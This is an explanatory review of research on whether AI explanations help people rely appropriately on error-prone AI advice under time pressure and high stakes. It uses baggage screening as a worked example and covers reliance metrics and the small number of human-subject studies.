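# Do explanations help people trust AI correctly when stakes are high, time is short and the AI often errs?

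## What explanations are expected to do, and how their effect is measured

Explainable AI (XAI) methods show a person why an AI system gave a particular output. A doctor who sees the word "malignant" beside a scan may also see a coloured patch on the part of the scan that most influenced that result. A loan officer who sees "reject" may also get a list of the figures that counted against the applicant. Supporters of XAI usually justify it by pointing to high-stakes decisions. They argue that AI systems err, but a person makes the final decision, and an explanation gives that person a chance to catch an error before it does harm.

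Airport baggage screening is a hard case for that argument. At busy times, a screener often has three to five seconds for each X-ray image. Uniting Aviation's *Artificial intelligence* describes an "operator assist" arrangement, in which software points out possible prohibited items but the operator still looks at every image. Suppose the software flags a bag and colours in a dense shape beside a laptop to show why. The screener can accept the verdict and send the bag for a search, or reject it and let the bag through. If the shape is a folded umbrella frame, the AI has raised a false alarm, and the coloured patch may help the screener see that. If the bag holds a knife and the software flags nothing, the AI has made a miss, and the screener may have no patch to inspect. Studying an explanation also uses up some of the few seconds the screener has for the bag.

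Whether an explanation helps this screener is still largely a guess. Many experiments test explanations on people who can take as long as they like and lose little by being wrong. Few combine an explanation with a tight time limit, real consequences for mistakes and an AI that the person has seen go wrong. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) describes part of this gap, noting that earlier experiments used weighty subjects such as loan defaults but the outcome had little tangible effect on participants.

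### What each kind of explanation should let a person notice

Most explanations in this field are local, meaning they concern one output. A global explanation describes the model as a whole, which is of little use to someone checking one bag on a screen. Human-factors researchers, who study pilots, operators and other users of automated aids, call it "automation transparency" when an aid displays its reasoning, and sometimes its confidence or the outcome it expects.

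Feature highlighting marks the parts of the input that most influenced the AI's output. For text, a common technique is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). It repeatedly removes words from the text, records how the AI's output changes, and fits a simple weighted sum to those changes. The words with the largest weights get the strongest colour. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, used LIME in a task where people had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. A reader who sees that the AI relied on the name of a city has a reason to doubt its verdict. Highlighting can also show people their own mistakes. Schemmer and colleagues imagine a child who has only seen big dogs and takes a very small one for a rat. The AI answers "dog" and highlights the part of the picture that decided it, and the child learns that the first answer was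 wrong. An explanation that helps people notice the AI's mistakes doesn't necessarily help them notice their own, or the reverse.

A saliency map applies the same idea to images by colouring the pixels that most influenced the output. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), lay participants judged an AI's verdicts on skin lesions. They saw a melanoma score from 0 to 100, a score for how reliable the prediction was on that image, and a saliency map with an outline of the lesion drawn by experts. Colour on the lesion suggests that the AI used the relevant part of the picture, while colour on a stray hair or the edge of the photograph would be a warning. But a sensible-looking map is weak evidence that the verdict is right. In one example, the melanoma score was 98 and the map overlapped the experts' outline by 90%, but the reliability score was only 11.

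Example-based explanations show past cases that the AI treats as similar to the present one. If those cases look nothing like the bag on the screen, the AI's verdict is poorly supported. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) lists two related methods: prototypes, which are typical members of a category, and counterfactuals, which show how the input would have to differ for the AI to change its answer. With all three methods, the person has to look at more than one thing, which takes time.

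Written reasons argue for the verdict in sentences. They can include details a reader can check ("two metal edges meet at a right angle"), and a reader needs no training to follow them. But a fluent paragraph can support almost anything. Haduong and Smith had ChatGPT explain why a review had received a given label, and they point out that the same review could get an explanation for either label. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people tend to believe plausible long explanations without closely examining their accuracy or logic.

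With each of these methods, the person has to do the checking by comparing the coloured patch with the object, the old case with the new one, or the sentence with the image. This requires knowledge of the task and takes up seconds of the person's time.

### Trust, reliance and the AI's actual reliability

Reliability, trust and reliance are easy to confuse. The AI's reliability is how often it is right on the cases at hand. Trust is an attitude, a person's belief that the AI will help them reach their goal when they are uncertain and have something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the AI's advice. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) takes the distinction between trust and reliance from a 2004 paper by John Lee and Katrina See, and argues that researchers should measure trust with questionnaires and reliance by observing what people do.

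Advice can be correct or wrong, and a person can follow it or reject it. For a yes-or-no decision that gives four outcomes.

| | The person follows the advice | The person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is correct** | Right decision | Wrong decision (underreliance) |
| **The advice is wrong** | Wrong decision (overreliance) | Right decision |

Appropriate reliance means following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice (the top left and bottom right cells of the table). Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives this as one common definition and adds that explanations have rarely led to appropriate reliance.

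The goal is sometimes mistakenly defined as "more trust". Anything that merely persuades people to follow the AI makes them accept more of its wrong advice as well as more of its correct advice. Schemmer and colleagues found that participants who trusted the AI more were more likely to let it correct their errors, but less likely to keep a right answer when it contradicted them.

However, if an AI is right far more often than the person, following it blindly gives better results than a clumsy attempt to sort good advice from bad. Schemmer and colleagues accept this when the AI's mistakes are random, with no pattern a person could recognise. The best policy is then always to follow whichever of the two is more accurate. Judging case by case helps only when there are signs that distinguish the mistakes. An explanation can therefore improve a screener's decision only if the AI's mistakes on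 bags have such signs, the explanation makes them visible, and the screener can see them in the time allowed.

### The measures, worked through one set of bags

In this invented example, 20 bags pass through a scanner, and the AI judges 15 correctly and 5 incorrectly. Two groups of screeners first judge each bag without the AI, then see its verdict and give a final answer. In their first answers, both groups are right on 10 of the 15 bags that the AI gets right and 4 of the 5 that it gets wrong, for a total of 14. The groups differ only in how they respond to the AI's verdict.

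| Situation | Bags | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI correct, first answer right | 10 | keeps all 10 | keeps all 10 |
| AI correct, first answer wrong | 5 | switches on 4 | switches on 2 |
| AI wrong, first answer right | 4 | keeps 3, switches on 1 | keeps 1, switches on 3 |
| AI wrong, first answer wrong | 1 | stays wrong | stays wrong |

**Overreliance rate** is the share of cases with wrong advice in which the person's final answer matches that advice. Group A gives the AI's wrong answer on 2 of 5 bags, so its rate is 40%. It switched to the wrong answer on one of those bags and had already chosen it on the other. Group B gives the AI's wrong answer on 4 of 5, so its rate is 80%.

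**Relative AI reliance (RAIR)** is the share of initially wrong answers that correct advice puts right:

RAIR = (wrong first answers changed to match correct advice) ÷ (all wrong first answers that met correct advice)

For group A that is 4/5, or 80%; for group B, 2/5, or 40%.

**Relative self-reliance (RSR)** is the share of initially right answers that the person keeps against wrong advice:

RSR = (right first answers kept against wrong advice) ÷ (all right first answers that met wrong advice)

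Group A scores 3/4 (75%) and group B scores 1/4 (25%). Schemmer and colleagues introduced RAIR and RSR as a pair. Both range from 0 to 1, and 1 is ideal.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 80% | 80% |
| Overreliance rate | 40% | 80% |
| RAIR | 80% | 40% |
| RSR | 75% | 25% |
| Final accuracy | 85% | 65% |

The top row shows that both groups agree with the AI on 16 bags out of 20. An experimenter who recorded only agreement would report no difference between them, although group B accepts twice as much wrong advice and its accuracy is 20 percentage points lower. Group B follows 80% of the AI's correct verdicts (12 of 15) and 80% of its wrong ones (4 of 5), so it is not telling good advice from bad at all. It would have been more accurate if it had ignored the AI (70%) or always followed it (75%).

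*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point with an example of ten decisions. The AI is right on seven, and the person follows its advice on seven. If those are the same seven, final accuracy is 100%. If the person still follows the advice seven times but one, two or three of those recommendations are wrong, accuracy is 80%, 60% or 40%. The paper also shows more generally that someone who cannot tell correct advice from wrong can expect to score no better than the AI alone.

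In the invented example, each group's final score is the 15 bags that the AI gets right, plus the wrong verdicts that the screener overrules (RSR × 4), minus the correct verdicts that the screener rejects ((1 − RAIR) × 5). Group A gets 15 + 3 − 1 = 17 bags right, and group B gets 15 + 1 − 3 = 13. According to Schemmer and colleagues, a person improves on the AI only if the gains from self-reliance exceed the losses from ignoring good advice. This condition assumes that people keep their answers when the AI agrees with them.

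The same behaviour can produce different overreliance rates depending on the denominator, so rates from different papers are comparable only if they use the same one. Group A's rate is 40% if every case of wrong advice counts. Some researchers count only the cases in which a person switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one, which gives 1 − RSR, or 25%. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) divides the same switches by all cases in which the person and the AI initially disagreed. There are nine such cases, so the rate is 11%.

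The narrower counts make sense because on one bag group A made the AI's mistake before it saw the AI's verdict, and it seems unfair to blame the advice for that. But separating the errors people make on their own from those that follow the advice requires a first answer from the person alone. Asking for one alters the task, since a screener with four seconds gives only one answer. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that people who have already worked on a case may react differently to advice, and may cling to their first answer. Researchers can instead collect the unaided answers on another day. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images without help, then saw the same images two weeks later with an AI's estimate. Researchers can also settle for the overreliance rate, which needs only the final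 answer.

**Weight of advice** is for answers on a scale:

weight of advice = (final − initial) ÷ (advice − initial)

Suppose the same screeners rate from 0 to 100 how likely each bag is to hold a prohibited item. On a bag with a knife in it, a screener in group A starts at 20, sees the AI's rating of 80 and finishes at 65. The weight of advice is (65 − 20)/(80 − 20) = 0.75. On a harmless bag that the AI rates at 90, the screener starts at 30 and finishes at 45, a weight of 15/60 = 0.25. RSR counts this as a success because the final answer is still "harmless", even though the screener moved a quarter of the way towards the wrong advice. A screener in group B who goes from 30 to 75 on that bag gives the wrong advice a weight of 0.75, the same weight the group A screener gave the correct advice. An average over all bags would hide whether screeners give correct advice more weight than wrong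 advice, so weight of advice is informative about appropriate reliance only if the experimenter reports it separately for each.

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, 1 means they adopted it fully, and a negative weight means they moved away from it. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the formula then divides by zero. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards outside advice on average. They also warn that many researchers clip values to the range 0 to 1, which can distort the average.

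### What the measures pick up when explanations appear

In the hotel-review experiment, Schemmer and colleagues gave 199 people 16 reviews each. The classifier was 86% accurate on its ordinary test data, but the researchers chose reviews so that half of its verdicts were wrong, to have enough mistakes to study. Highlighting words raised RAIR from 29.6% to 38.9%, a difference right at the conventional threshold of statistical significance. RSR fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, which could easily be chance. So the highlighting seems to have helped people accept corrections, but it had no measurable effect on how well they caught the AI's mistakes. These results may not apply to the screener, a trained professional who has more knowledge to check the highlighted words against. The participants had little such knowledge, and on their own they were right about 55% of the time in a task where guessing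 gives 50%.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that RAIR was higher with examples than with feature highlighting, though the estimate was very imprecise, with a 99% confidence interval from 0.3% to 32.9%. RSR was between 1.0% and 24.6% lower with examples than with no explanation at all, so reporting only RAIR would have made the examples look successful.

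A single combined score can mislead in the same way. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The gain came entirely from trials where the AI was correct. When the AI was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them. The gain is useful if the aim is a better average, but it does not support the usual argument for explanations in high-stakes work, which is that they let people stop the AI's errors.

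### Why questionnaires and behaviour disagree

The highlighting in the hotel-review experiment changed what people did but barely changed their stated trust, which was 4.45 on a seven-point scale without explanations and 4.40 with them. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of the field, reports a similar discrepancy between self-reports and behaviour in several of the studies it covers. It also reports that researchers use self-reports more than any other measure. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between questionnaire answers and how often people followed the AI's advice was 0.425, so the answers accounted for about 18% (0.425 squared) of the variation in how often they did so.

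Trust questionnaires and measures of reliance disagree partly because they measure different things. A questionnaire normally asks about the system as a whole, often once, at the end of a session. A baggage screener decides whether to rely on the software for each bag, and can think well of it overall but still reject its verdict on an umbrella. The measures also disagree because trust is not the only thing that affects a decision. Schoeffer and colleagues hold that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance when time constraints, perceived risk or self-confidence also influence the person.

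In *The Dynamics of Trust in XAI*, Abbaspour Onari, Baer and colleagues (2026) asked 360 people to classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous. After a training round with explanations, participants saw 20 new mushrooms and, for each one, could either decide alone or hand the decision to the AI without seeing its answer. They handed over only 35% of the decisions, though nearly nine in ten said they knew little or nothing about identifying mushrooms. Self-confidence may well explain this. They were wrong on 44.8% of the decisions they kept, while the AI was wrong on roughly 20% of those it received. Afterwards, their stated trust in the AI had gone up, so the final questionnaire alone would have given the impression that they relied on it more than they did. Handing over a decision without seeing the AI's answer is a stricter test of reliance than accepting an answer on a screen, so the 35%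 is not an ordinary rate of reliance.

Research on explanations and trust looks more contradictory than it is because researchers use "trust" to mean different things. Scharowski and colleagues compare two experiments that set out to measure it. Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan counted how often people followed the AI's prediction, and found that explanations raised trust. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues used a survey scale, and found that explanations left trust unchanged. Both findings can be true because the first experiment measured reliance and the second measured an attitude.

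Counting agreements is no substitute for asking people about trust, though. Group A agreed with the AI on 16 bags, but on 11 of them the screeners had reached the same answer before they saw the AI's verdict, so those agreements don't show whether they trusted it. Raees and Papangelis also criticise the agreement rate as a measure of appropriate reliance, because it does not account for whether the advice was correct. Agreement can also reduce the checking that explanations are meant to prompt. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people scrutinise an AI's reasoning less when they share its conclusion, which suggests that an explanation will help least when the screener and the AI have made the same mistake about a bag.

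A time limit can also raise the agreement rate without any change in trust, because a screener who doubts the AI's verdict but has no time left to check it may accept it anyway.

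## What has been tested so far, and why pressure and errors are often left out

### What explanations do when nobody is hurried

AI advice usually improves people's decisions, but adding an explanation makes little further difference, even when people have time to study it. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies in which people sorted cases into categories. People who had both advice and explanations outscored unaided people by 0.52 standard deviations (a measure of how widely participants' scores are spread), but outscored people who had the advice alone by only 0.09. If participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, 0.09 amounts to nine more correct decisions in a thousand.

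Even the estimate of 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study for risk of bias, partly by checking whether the researchers had explained how they assigned people to groups. In the four studies with a high risk of bias, explanations added 0.28 standard deviations. In those with a low risk, they added 0.05, which could easily be due to chance. The kind of explanation made no reliable difference, with estimates of 0.11 for feature highlighting, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals.

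An early experiment had similar results. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan and Marusich, 2020) found that the AI's accuracy was the best predictor of participants' accuracy. Participants could tell to some extent when the AI was wrong, but explanations did not make them noticeably better at it.

Fluent written reasons might work better than coloured words or lists of numbers. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested such reasons on 320 people in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. Each participant used tables of facts to judge either whether a student would pass a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. Some participants saw only a prediction from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. Others also saw a paragraph of reasons, which the model had written in a neutral, persuasive or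 extremely persuasive style. After each of 20 decisions, participants learned whether they had been right.

None of the three styles of explanation measurably changed accuracy. People followed the AI more often when it gave neutral reasons than when it gave only a prediction. However, in an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that reliance on wrong predictions had risen as much as reliance on correct ones, and in some cases more. The extremely persuasive reasons also made people slower. About 30% of participants who saw only the AI's prediction were more accurate than the AI, compared with 23% of those who saw persuasive reasons of either strength, though that difference could be due to chance.

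Other kinds of explanation can have the same effect. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), people who used explanation interfaces reported better understanding and more trust, and these gains partly accounted for an increase in overreliance. Participants who trusted the AI more accepted more of its corrections but also gave up more of their own right answers, and the two effects cancelled out. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), a meta-analysis, finds a positive correlation between explainability and trust, but the results vary so much between studies that the average means little.

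*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) is one exception. Experts in manufacturing received AI advice either with or without a heatmap, and their median error rate with the heatmap was one fifth of the rate without it. They were doing a version of their real work and presumably knew what a fault looks like, so they could compare the coloured area with the product. Someone guessing a stranger's income has much less to check an explanation against.

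Feedback may also matter. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed 74 studies that Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues had combined in 2024, comparing the person and the AI working together with whichever of the two did better alone. When people saw explanations but never learned the right answers, the pair did worse than the better of the two by 0.31 standard deviations. When they also learned the right answers, the pair did better by 0.30, though this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no gain.

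Feedback could plausibly help, because a screener who finds out which verdicts were wrong can learn what the coloured patch tends to look like on those bags. But none of the 74 studies directly compared feedback with no feedback, so the difference may have some other cause. Marusich and colleagues gave feedback after every decision, and their explanations still did not improve accuracy, possibly because twenty decisions were too few to learn from.

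### How many papers test explanations on people

All these results come from a small part of the field. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched Scopus, a large database of academic papers, and found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. Only 253 had a title or abstract with a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback". The team read those and found that 128 had tested a method on people, or 0.7% of the total. Suh told MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, that they had expected 30% to 40%.

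The true share is almost certainly higher than 0.7%. The search found a paper only if a word such as "human" or "user" came just before a word such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation" or "interview". "Study" was not on the list, so the search would miss an abstract that mentioned "a user study with 200 participants" but none of the listed phrases. *Position* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) analysed 607 XAI papers with user studies, nearly five times as many as Suh's team found. If all 607 were among the 18,254 papers, the share would be 3.3%.

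The share also depends on which papers count as XAI. Suh and colleagues cite a survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one in five had tested a method on users. They also accept that some papers need no such test. For example, a scientist who uses an explanation method to discover a physical principle can check the principle directly. But their main conclusion still holds because, as they point out, 93% of the papers would have no human test even if their count were too low by a factor of ten.

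Including a human test is a weak standard for evaluation. Of the 128 papers that met it, 13 did not report how many people took part, and several had only two or three experts as participants. Some researchers only asked participants whether they found the method explainable, or compared it with an alternative that was obviously worse.

Pičulin and colleagues looked more closely at the quality of user studies and conclude that most lack a baseline or a placebo explanation, and that their participants and settings bear little resemblance to those the method is meant for. A baseline would be a group that gets the AI's advice without an explanation. Without such a group, an improvement might come entirely from the advice.

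A placebo explanation looks like a real one but contains no useful information about the output. For the baggage screener, it could be a coloured patch in a random place. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) argues that almost any explanation that isn't obviously false will satisfy users more than no explanation, so doing better than no explanation proves little. A placebo would be even more useful in an experiment with a time limit. A random patch also takes up some of the screener's attention, so comparing it with a real explanation would separate the benefit of the information from the effect of having to look at it.

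### Who takes part, and what reviewers record

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance by what people did. Twenty used lay people or crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, and seven used a simulated AI. In 45% of the studies, the task was unrelated to the participants' expertise. The review covers only peer-reviewed papers since 2018 that used particular measures of reliance. It would exclude an experiment with radiologists that reported only their accuracy, so the figure of 20 out of 22 does not apply to research on AI advice in general.

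Small or unrepresentative samples are a bigger problem when researchers generalize too far from them. Peters and Carman examined 220 XAI user studies from 2012 to 2022 and found that 88.2% gave no reason for their sample size, yet 68.2% drew conclusions about users or people in general.

It is harder to tell how many experiments put their participants under pressure. Berger and colleagues come closest to recording this, but they left out time limits and how often the AI was wrong. For each of 370 results, they noted whether people got feedback, how many decisions they made, whether they had other tasks at the same time and whether their pay depended on performance. The typical study had one session with 30 decisions. All 370 results came from laboratory or online settings in which people had a single task. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback in any condition, so participants in the other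 64 had to spot the AI's mistakes themselves.

Haag considered the AI's accuracy as a possible reason why explanations help in some studies and not in others, but could not test this, partly because most studies did not report the measures needed. Haag also left out decision time and suggests that later work include it.

Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, sorted 37 studies by the users' expertise, the type of decision and the type of data, but not by time limits, stakes or error rates. They criticise studies for using tasks without a realistic context and for testing too rarely with the intended users. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, reviewed 100 articles to find out how researchers define, design and measure explainability.

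Some reviewers describe the stakes of a study, but usually based on its topic rather than the consequences of a mistake for participants. For example, Raees and Papangelis refer to high-stakes and low-stakes domains. So these reviews support the claim that realistic tests are scarce, but they give no figure for how many experiments have combined explanations with time pressure, real stakes and visible errors.

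### Why researchers leave these conditions out

Researchers cannot let a real knife through a checkpoint to test whether a saliency map helps screeners find it, so they simulate the case and replace the harm with something acceptable, usually money. Even a financial stake is often missing. Marusich and colleagues, for example, paid each participant $5 for taking part. Of the 370 results that Berger and colleagues examined, 141 came from conditions in which pay depended on performance and 88 from conditions with no incentive. The papers gave no information about incentives for the remaining 141.

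Experiments can easily combine financial incentives with a time limit. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), participants had five minutes to classify 30 distorted images, an average of ten seconds each, and could earn bonuses. Beside each image they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, but no explanation. Ethical concerns therefore explain why experiments don't expose people to serious harm, but not why they leave out time limits or bonuses.

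Professionals are scarce, and their time is expensive. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes two projects with domain experts, one on fraud in online shopping and one on matching papers to peer reviewers. Popular explanation methods did not improve performance in either project, and the researchers found the user studies slow to run. The effects are also small, so studies need many participants to detect them. By the standard calculation, reliably detecting a benefit of 0.09 standard deviations would take nearly 2,000 people in each group, and few employers could spare that many screeners or pathologists.

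Slow studies also go out of date. Marusich and colleagues generated their explanations in March 2025, and newer language models appeared before they finished collecting data. After comparing their explanations with some from newer models, they did not expect the newer ones to produce very different results. Still, other researchers may prefer a topic on which they can publish sooner.

A good AI makes too few mistakes for a short experiment to measure overreliance well. If the baggage software is wrong on 5% of bags, a participant who judges 40 bags will see two wrong verdicts on average. About 13% of participants will see none (0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13), and about 40% will see at most one. For someone who sees exactly two, the overreliance rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

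Recruiting more people solves part of this problem. If 100 participants each see two errors, they make 200 decisions about wrong advice, which is enough for a rough average. But if they all judge the same 40 bags, the average depends on two wrong verdicts from the AI, and those two bags may be unusual.

Researchers could instead give each person more bags. On average, a person would have to check 400 bags to meet 20 errors. That takes 27 minutes at four seconds a bag, but more than three hours at 30 seconds a bag. Rare errors therefore make the unhurried comparison group harder to test than the group under time pressure.

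Misses are rarer still. Suppose 2% of bags hold a prohibited item and the software fails to flag one in ten of those. It would then miss an item in one of every 500 bags. A screener would have to judge about 10,000 bags to encounter 20 misses, which would take about 11 hours at four seconds per bag.

Researchers can get round this by making errors more common. In the hotel-review experiment, half of the AI's verdicts were wrong. Marusich and colleagues chose questions that are hard to answer from the facts given, and GPT-4o got roughly a quarter to a third of them wrong. Both methods produce plenty of errors to study, but the higher error rate also changes what participants should do.

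Suppose, as an invented example, that the coloured patch falls on an irrelevant part of the bag for 80% of the AI's wrong verdicts and 10% of its correct ones. The table shows how a screener should interpret such a patch at two error rates.

| In 1,000 bags | AI wrong on 5% | AI wrong on 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts with an odd patch | 40 of 50 | 400 of 500 |
| Correct verdicts with an odd patch | 95 of 950 | 50 of 500 |
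| Chance that the AI is wrong when the patch looks odd | 30% | 89% |

If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the screener should accept the verdict in the first case and overrule it in the second, even though the explanation is equally informative in both. Participants who have learned that the AI is wrong half the time may do well in the laboratory by overruling it, but the same habit would do harm at a checkpoint where the AI is wrong on one bag in twenty. An experiment with added errors can still show whether people notice the odd patch, but not how often they would act on it at work.

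Researchers can count errors only if they know the right answers. A screener who clears a bag rarely finds out what was in it, and a doctor may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was correct. Researchers can use old cases with known outcomes, but these are not typical. An archive of searched bags contains mostly bags that somebody found suspicious, so it leaves out objects that both the software and the screener missed. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting objects in test bags, but then they test only the hiding places they thought of.

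Adding a time limit makes the results harder to interpret. An adult who reads four words a second needs 20 seconds for an 80-word explanation. If participants have ten seconds per case and the explanation doesn't help them, they may not have finished reading it, or reading it may have left no time for the case itself. In either case, the result wouldn't show whether understanding the explanation helps people judge the AI's advice.

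Marusich and colleagues largely excluded reading speed from their measurements by showing the explanation word by word and starting the clock only when the text was complete. This is a sensible way to study judgement, but it leaves out much of the time an explanation takes. The program added a 250-millisecond delay to about a quarter of the words, so an 80-word text would take about five seconds to appear, which is at least as long as a screener at a busy checkpoint has for the whole bag.

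A time limit also makes it hard to measure reliance in the usual way. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed asked people for one answer before the AI's advice and another after it. A researcher who allows four seconds per bag will probably have to skip the first answer. RAIR and RSR can't be calculated without it, so the results would be hard to compare with most earlier work.

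Finally, researchers can publish a new explanation method without testing it on anyone. In some papers that Suh and colleagues reviewed, researchers skipped human tests because they considered their method explainable by design. More often, researchers rely on an automatic score. The most common kind, described in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), estimates how closely an explanation reflects the model's reasoning. For a saliency map, a program might blank out the pixels the map highlights and check whether the AI's output changes. This is quick and needs no participants.

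Researchers generally assume that people understand a model better when its explanations score higher. According to Baer and colleagues, nobody had tested this assumption with controlled levels of correctness before their experiment on 200 people. Even a perfect score would not show that an explanation helps people catch mistakes, because an explanation can exactly reflect the reasoning behind a wrong verdict and still convince the reader.

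Suh and colleagues reject bias and difficult recruitment as reasons not to test with human participants. They argue that the standard collections of images and texts used to test AI models also contain human biases and took a long time to assemble, yet researchers still use them.

### Related work on automation

The gap seems smaller when research outside XAI is included. Human-factors researchers have long studied how people work with unreliable aids, but they write about "automation" and "workload" more than about "AI" and "explanations". Marusich and colleagues note that following a system with little discernment is not a new problem, and cite Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*.

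Reviews of XAI tend to miss this work because of their search criteria. Suh and colleagues looked for words such as "transparent" or "explainable" next to "AI" or "machine learning". Their 18,254 papers would not include one on "automation transparency" that never mentioned AI or machine learning. Haag's search also required a term for AI or machine learning. Berger and colleagues recommend that future reviewers use broader search terms and include studies from before 2018, partly to cover human factors.

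Human-factors theory also covers time limits. Ziadeh and Knoche reproduce a well-known scale by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, which divides automation into ten levels. At level 4 the computer suggests one option, and at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves. At level 6 the computer acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. Ziadeh and Knoche found that the recommendation systems they discuss stayed at levels 4 and 5. Only 2 of the 370 results that Berger and colleagues reanalysed came from a system that acted unless the person vetoed it.

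Some experiments on automation closely resemble the baggage screener's situation. One of the studies with feedback in Berger and colleagues' analysis, by Melanie Boskemper and colleagues, simulated baggage screening and gave people an automated aid but no explanations. Berger and colleagues also cite an experiment by Tobias Rieger and others, who found that explaining an AI's weaknesses improved performance in a task that required people to control a changing situation. Tatasciore and Loft tested automation transparency under time pressure.

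Researchers have studied transparent aids under pressure, but few experiments also include real consequences and noticeable errors while using the saliency maps, examples and written reasons that XAI researchers develop. Findings about other displays may not apply to these explanations. For example, an operator might take in an aid's expected outcome at a glance, whereas a screener has to compare a coloured patch with the contents of the bag.

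## What a time limit does to the use of explanations

Comparing a coloured patch with the contents of a bag might take a screener two seconds. At a busy checkpoint, where the screener has four seconds per bag, that leaves two for the rest of the inspection. Checking the patch gives the screener a chance to catch the AI's mistake, but the shorter the deadline, the larger the share of the inspection time it takes up.

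### When checking is worth the time

Suppose a screener will go along with the AI's verdict on a bag unless something looks wrong. Checking the explanation helps if the verdict is wrong and the check reveals it. It does harm if the verdict is right and the check leads the screener to reject it anyway. The expected gain, in errors avoided per bag, is

gain = (chance the AI is wrong × chance that checking reveals it) − (chance the AI is right × chance that checking causes a false rejection)

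In a hypothetical case, an AI misjudges 20% of bags. By checking, the screener catches 60% of its wrong verdicts but also rejects 5% of its correct ones. Checking therefore reduces the error rate by 0.20 × 0.60 − 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.08, or eight errors per hundred bags.

A three-second check is worth making when there is no deadline, because it takes only a little patience. Under a deadline, those three seconds come out of the time for looking at the bag. If the check prevents eight errors per hundred and each second taken from the bag adds three, a three-second check causes nine errors, which is more than it prevents. A two-second check would cause only six, so it would still be worthwhile. On this account, slow explanations are the first to become useless as a deadline tightens, and quick ones may remain useful.

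A screener who gives up checking can either follow the AI or ignore it. The best policy is then to go with whichever is more accurate in the time available, the screener's own judgment or the AI's. If the AI is right on 80% of bags, a hurried screener who is right on 70% should follow it, and one who is right on 85% should ignore it. So the account predicts that people under a deadline will check less, but it doesn't predict whether they will rely on the AI more or less.

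People don't do this arithmetic at a checkpoint or while treating a trauma patient, but time pressure and cost can still affect how much information they seek. Letmathe and Noll (2021) asked participants how much information they wanted to buy before making an uncertain decision. Participants bought less under time pressure, except under a negative payoff scheme, where time pressure had no effect. They also bought less when information cost more.

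In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, participants assigned unmanned vehicles to missions with the help of a fallible decision aid. They could pay to verify its advice with a calculator. Participants who saw more of the aid's reasoning used the calculator less, and their decisions were no more accurate. They seem to have relied on the explanation instead of checking the advice. A deadline carries the same risk, because people in a hurry have more reason to skip the check.

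### How long people spend on an explanation

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, measured how much time different explanations took. They analysed decisions by 283 people, who each judged whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice, with no time limit. Some saw no explanation. The others were shown which facts about the student had influenced the AI most, through highlighting in the data table, a bar chart or a written description.

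All three formats carried the same kind of information but took very different amounts of time. People took 1.9 times as long to make the final choice with highlighting as with a suggestion alone, 3.2 times as long with the bar chart and 4.0 times as long with the text. These estimates are rough (the 95% confidence interval for text runs from 2.7 to 5.9). Part of the difference is reading time. Highlighting also had the advantage of appearing in a table that participants had already studied.

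People took only 54% as long over their final choice when the AI agreed with their first one. The cost-of-checking account predicts this, since a person who already agrees with the AI sees little to gain from examining its reasons.

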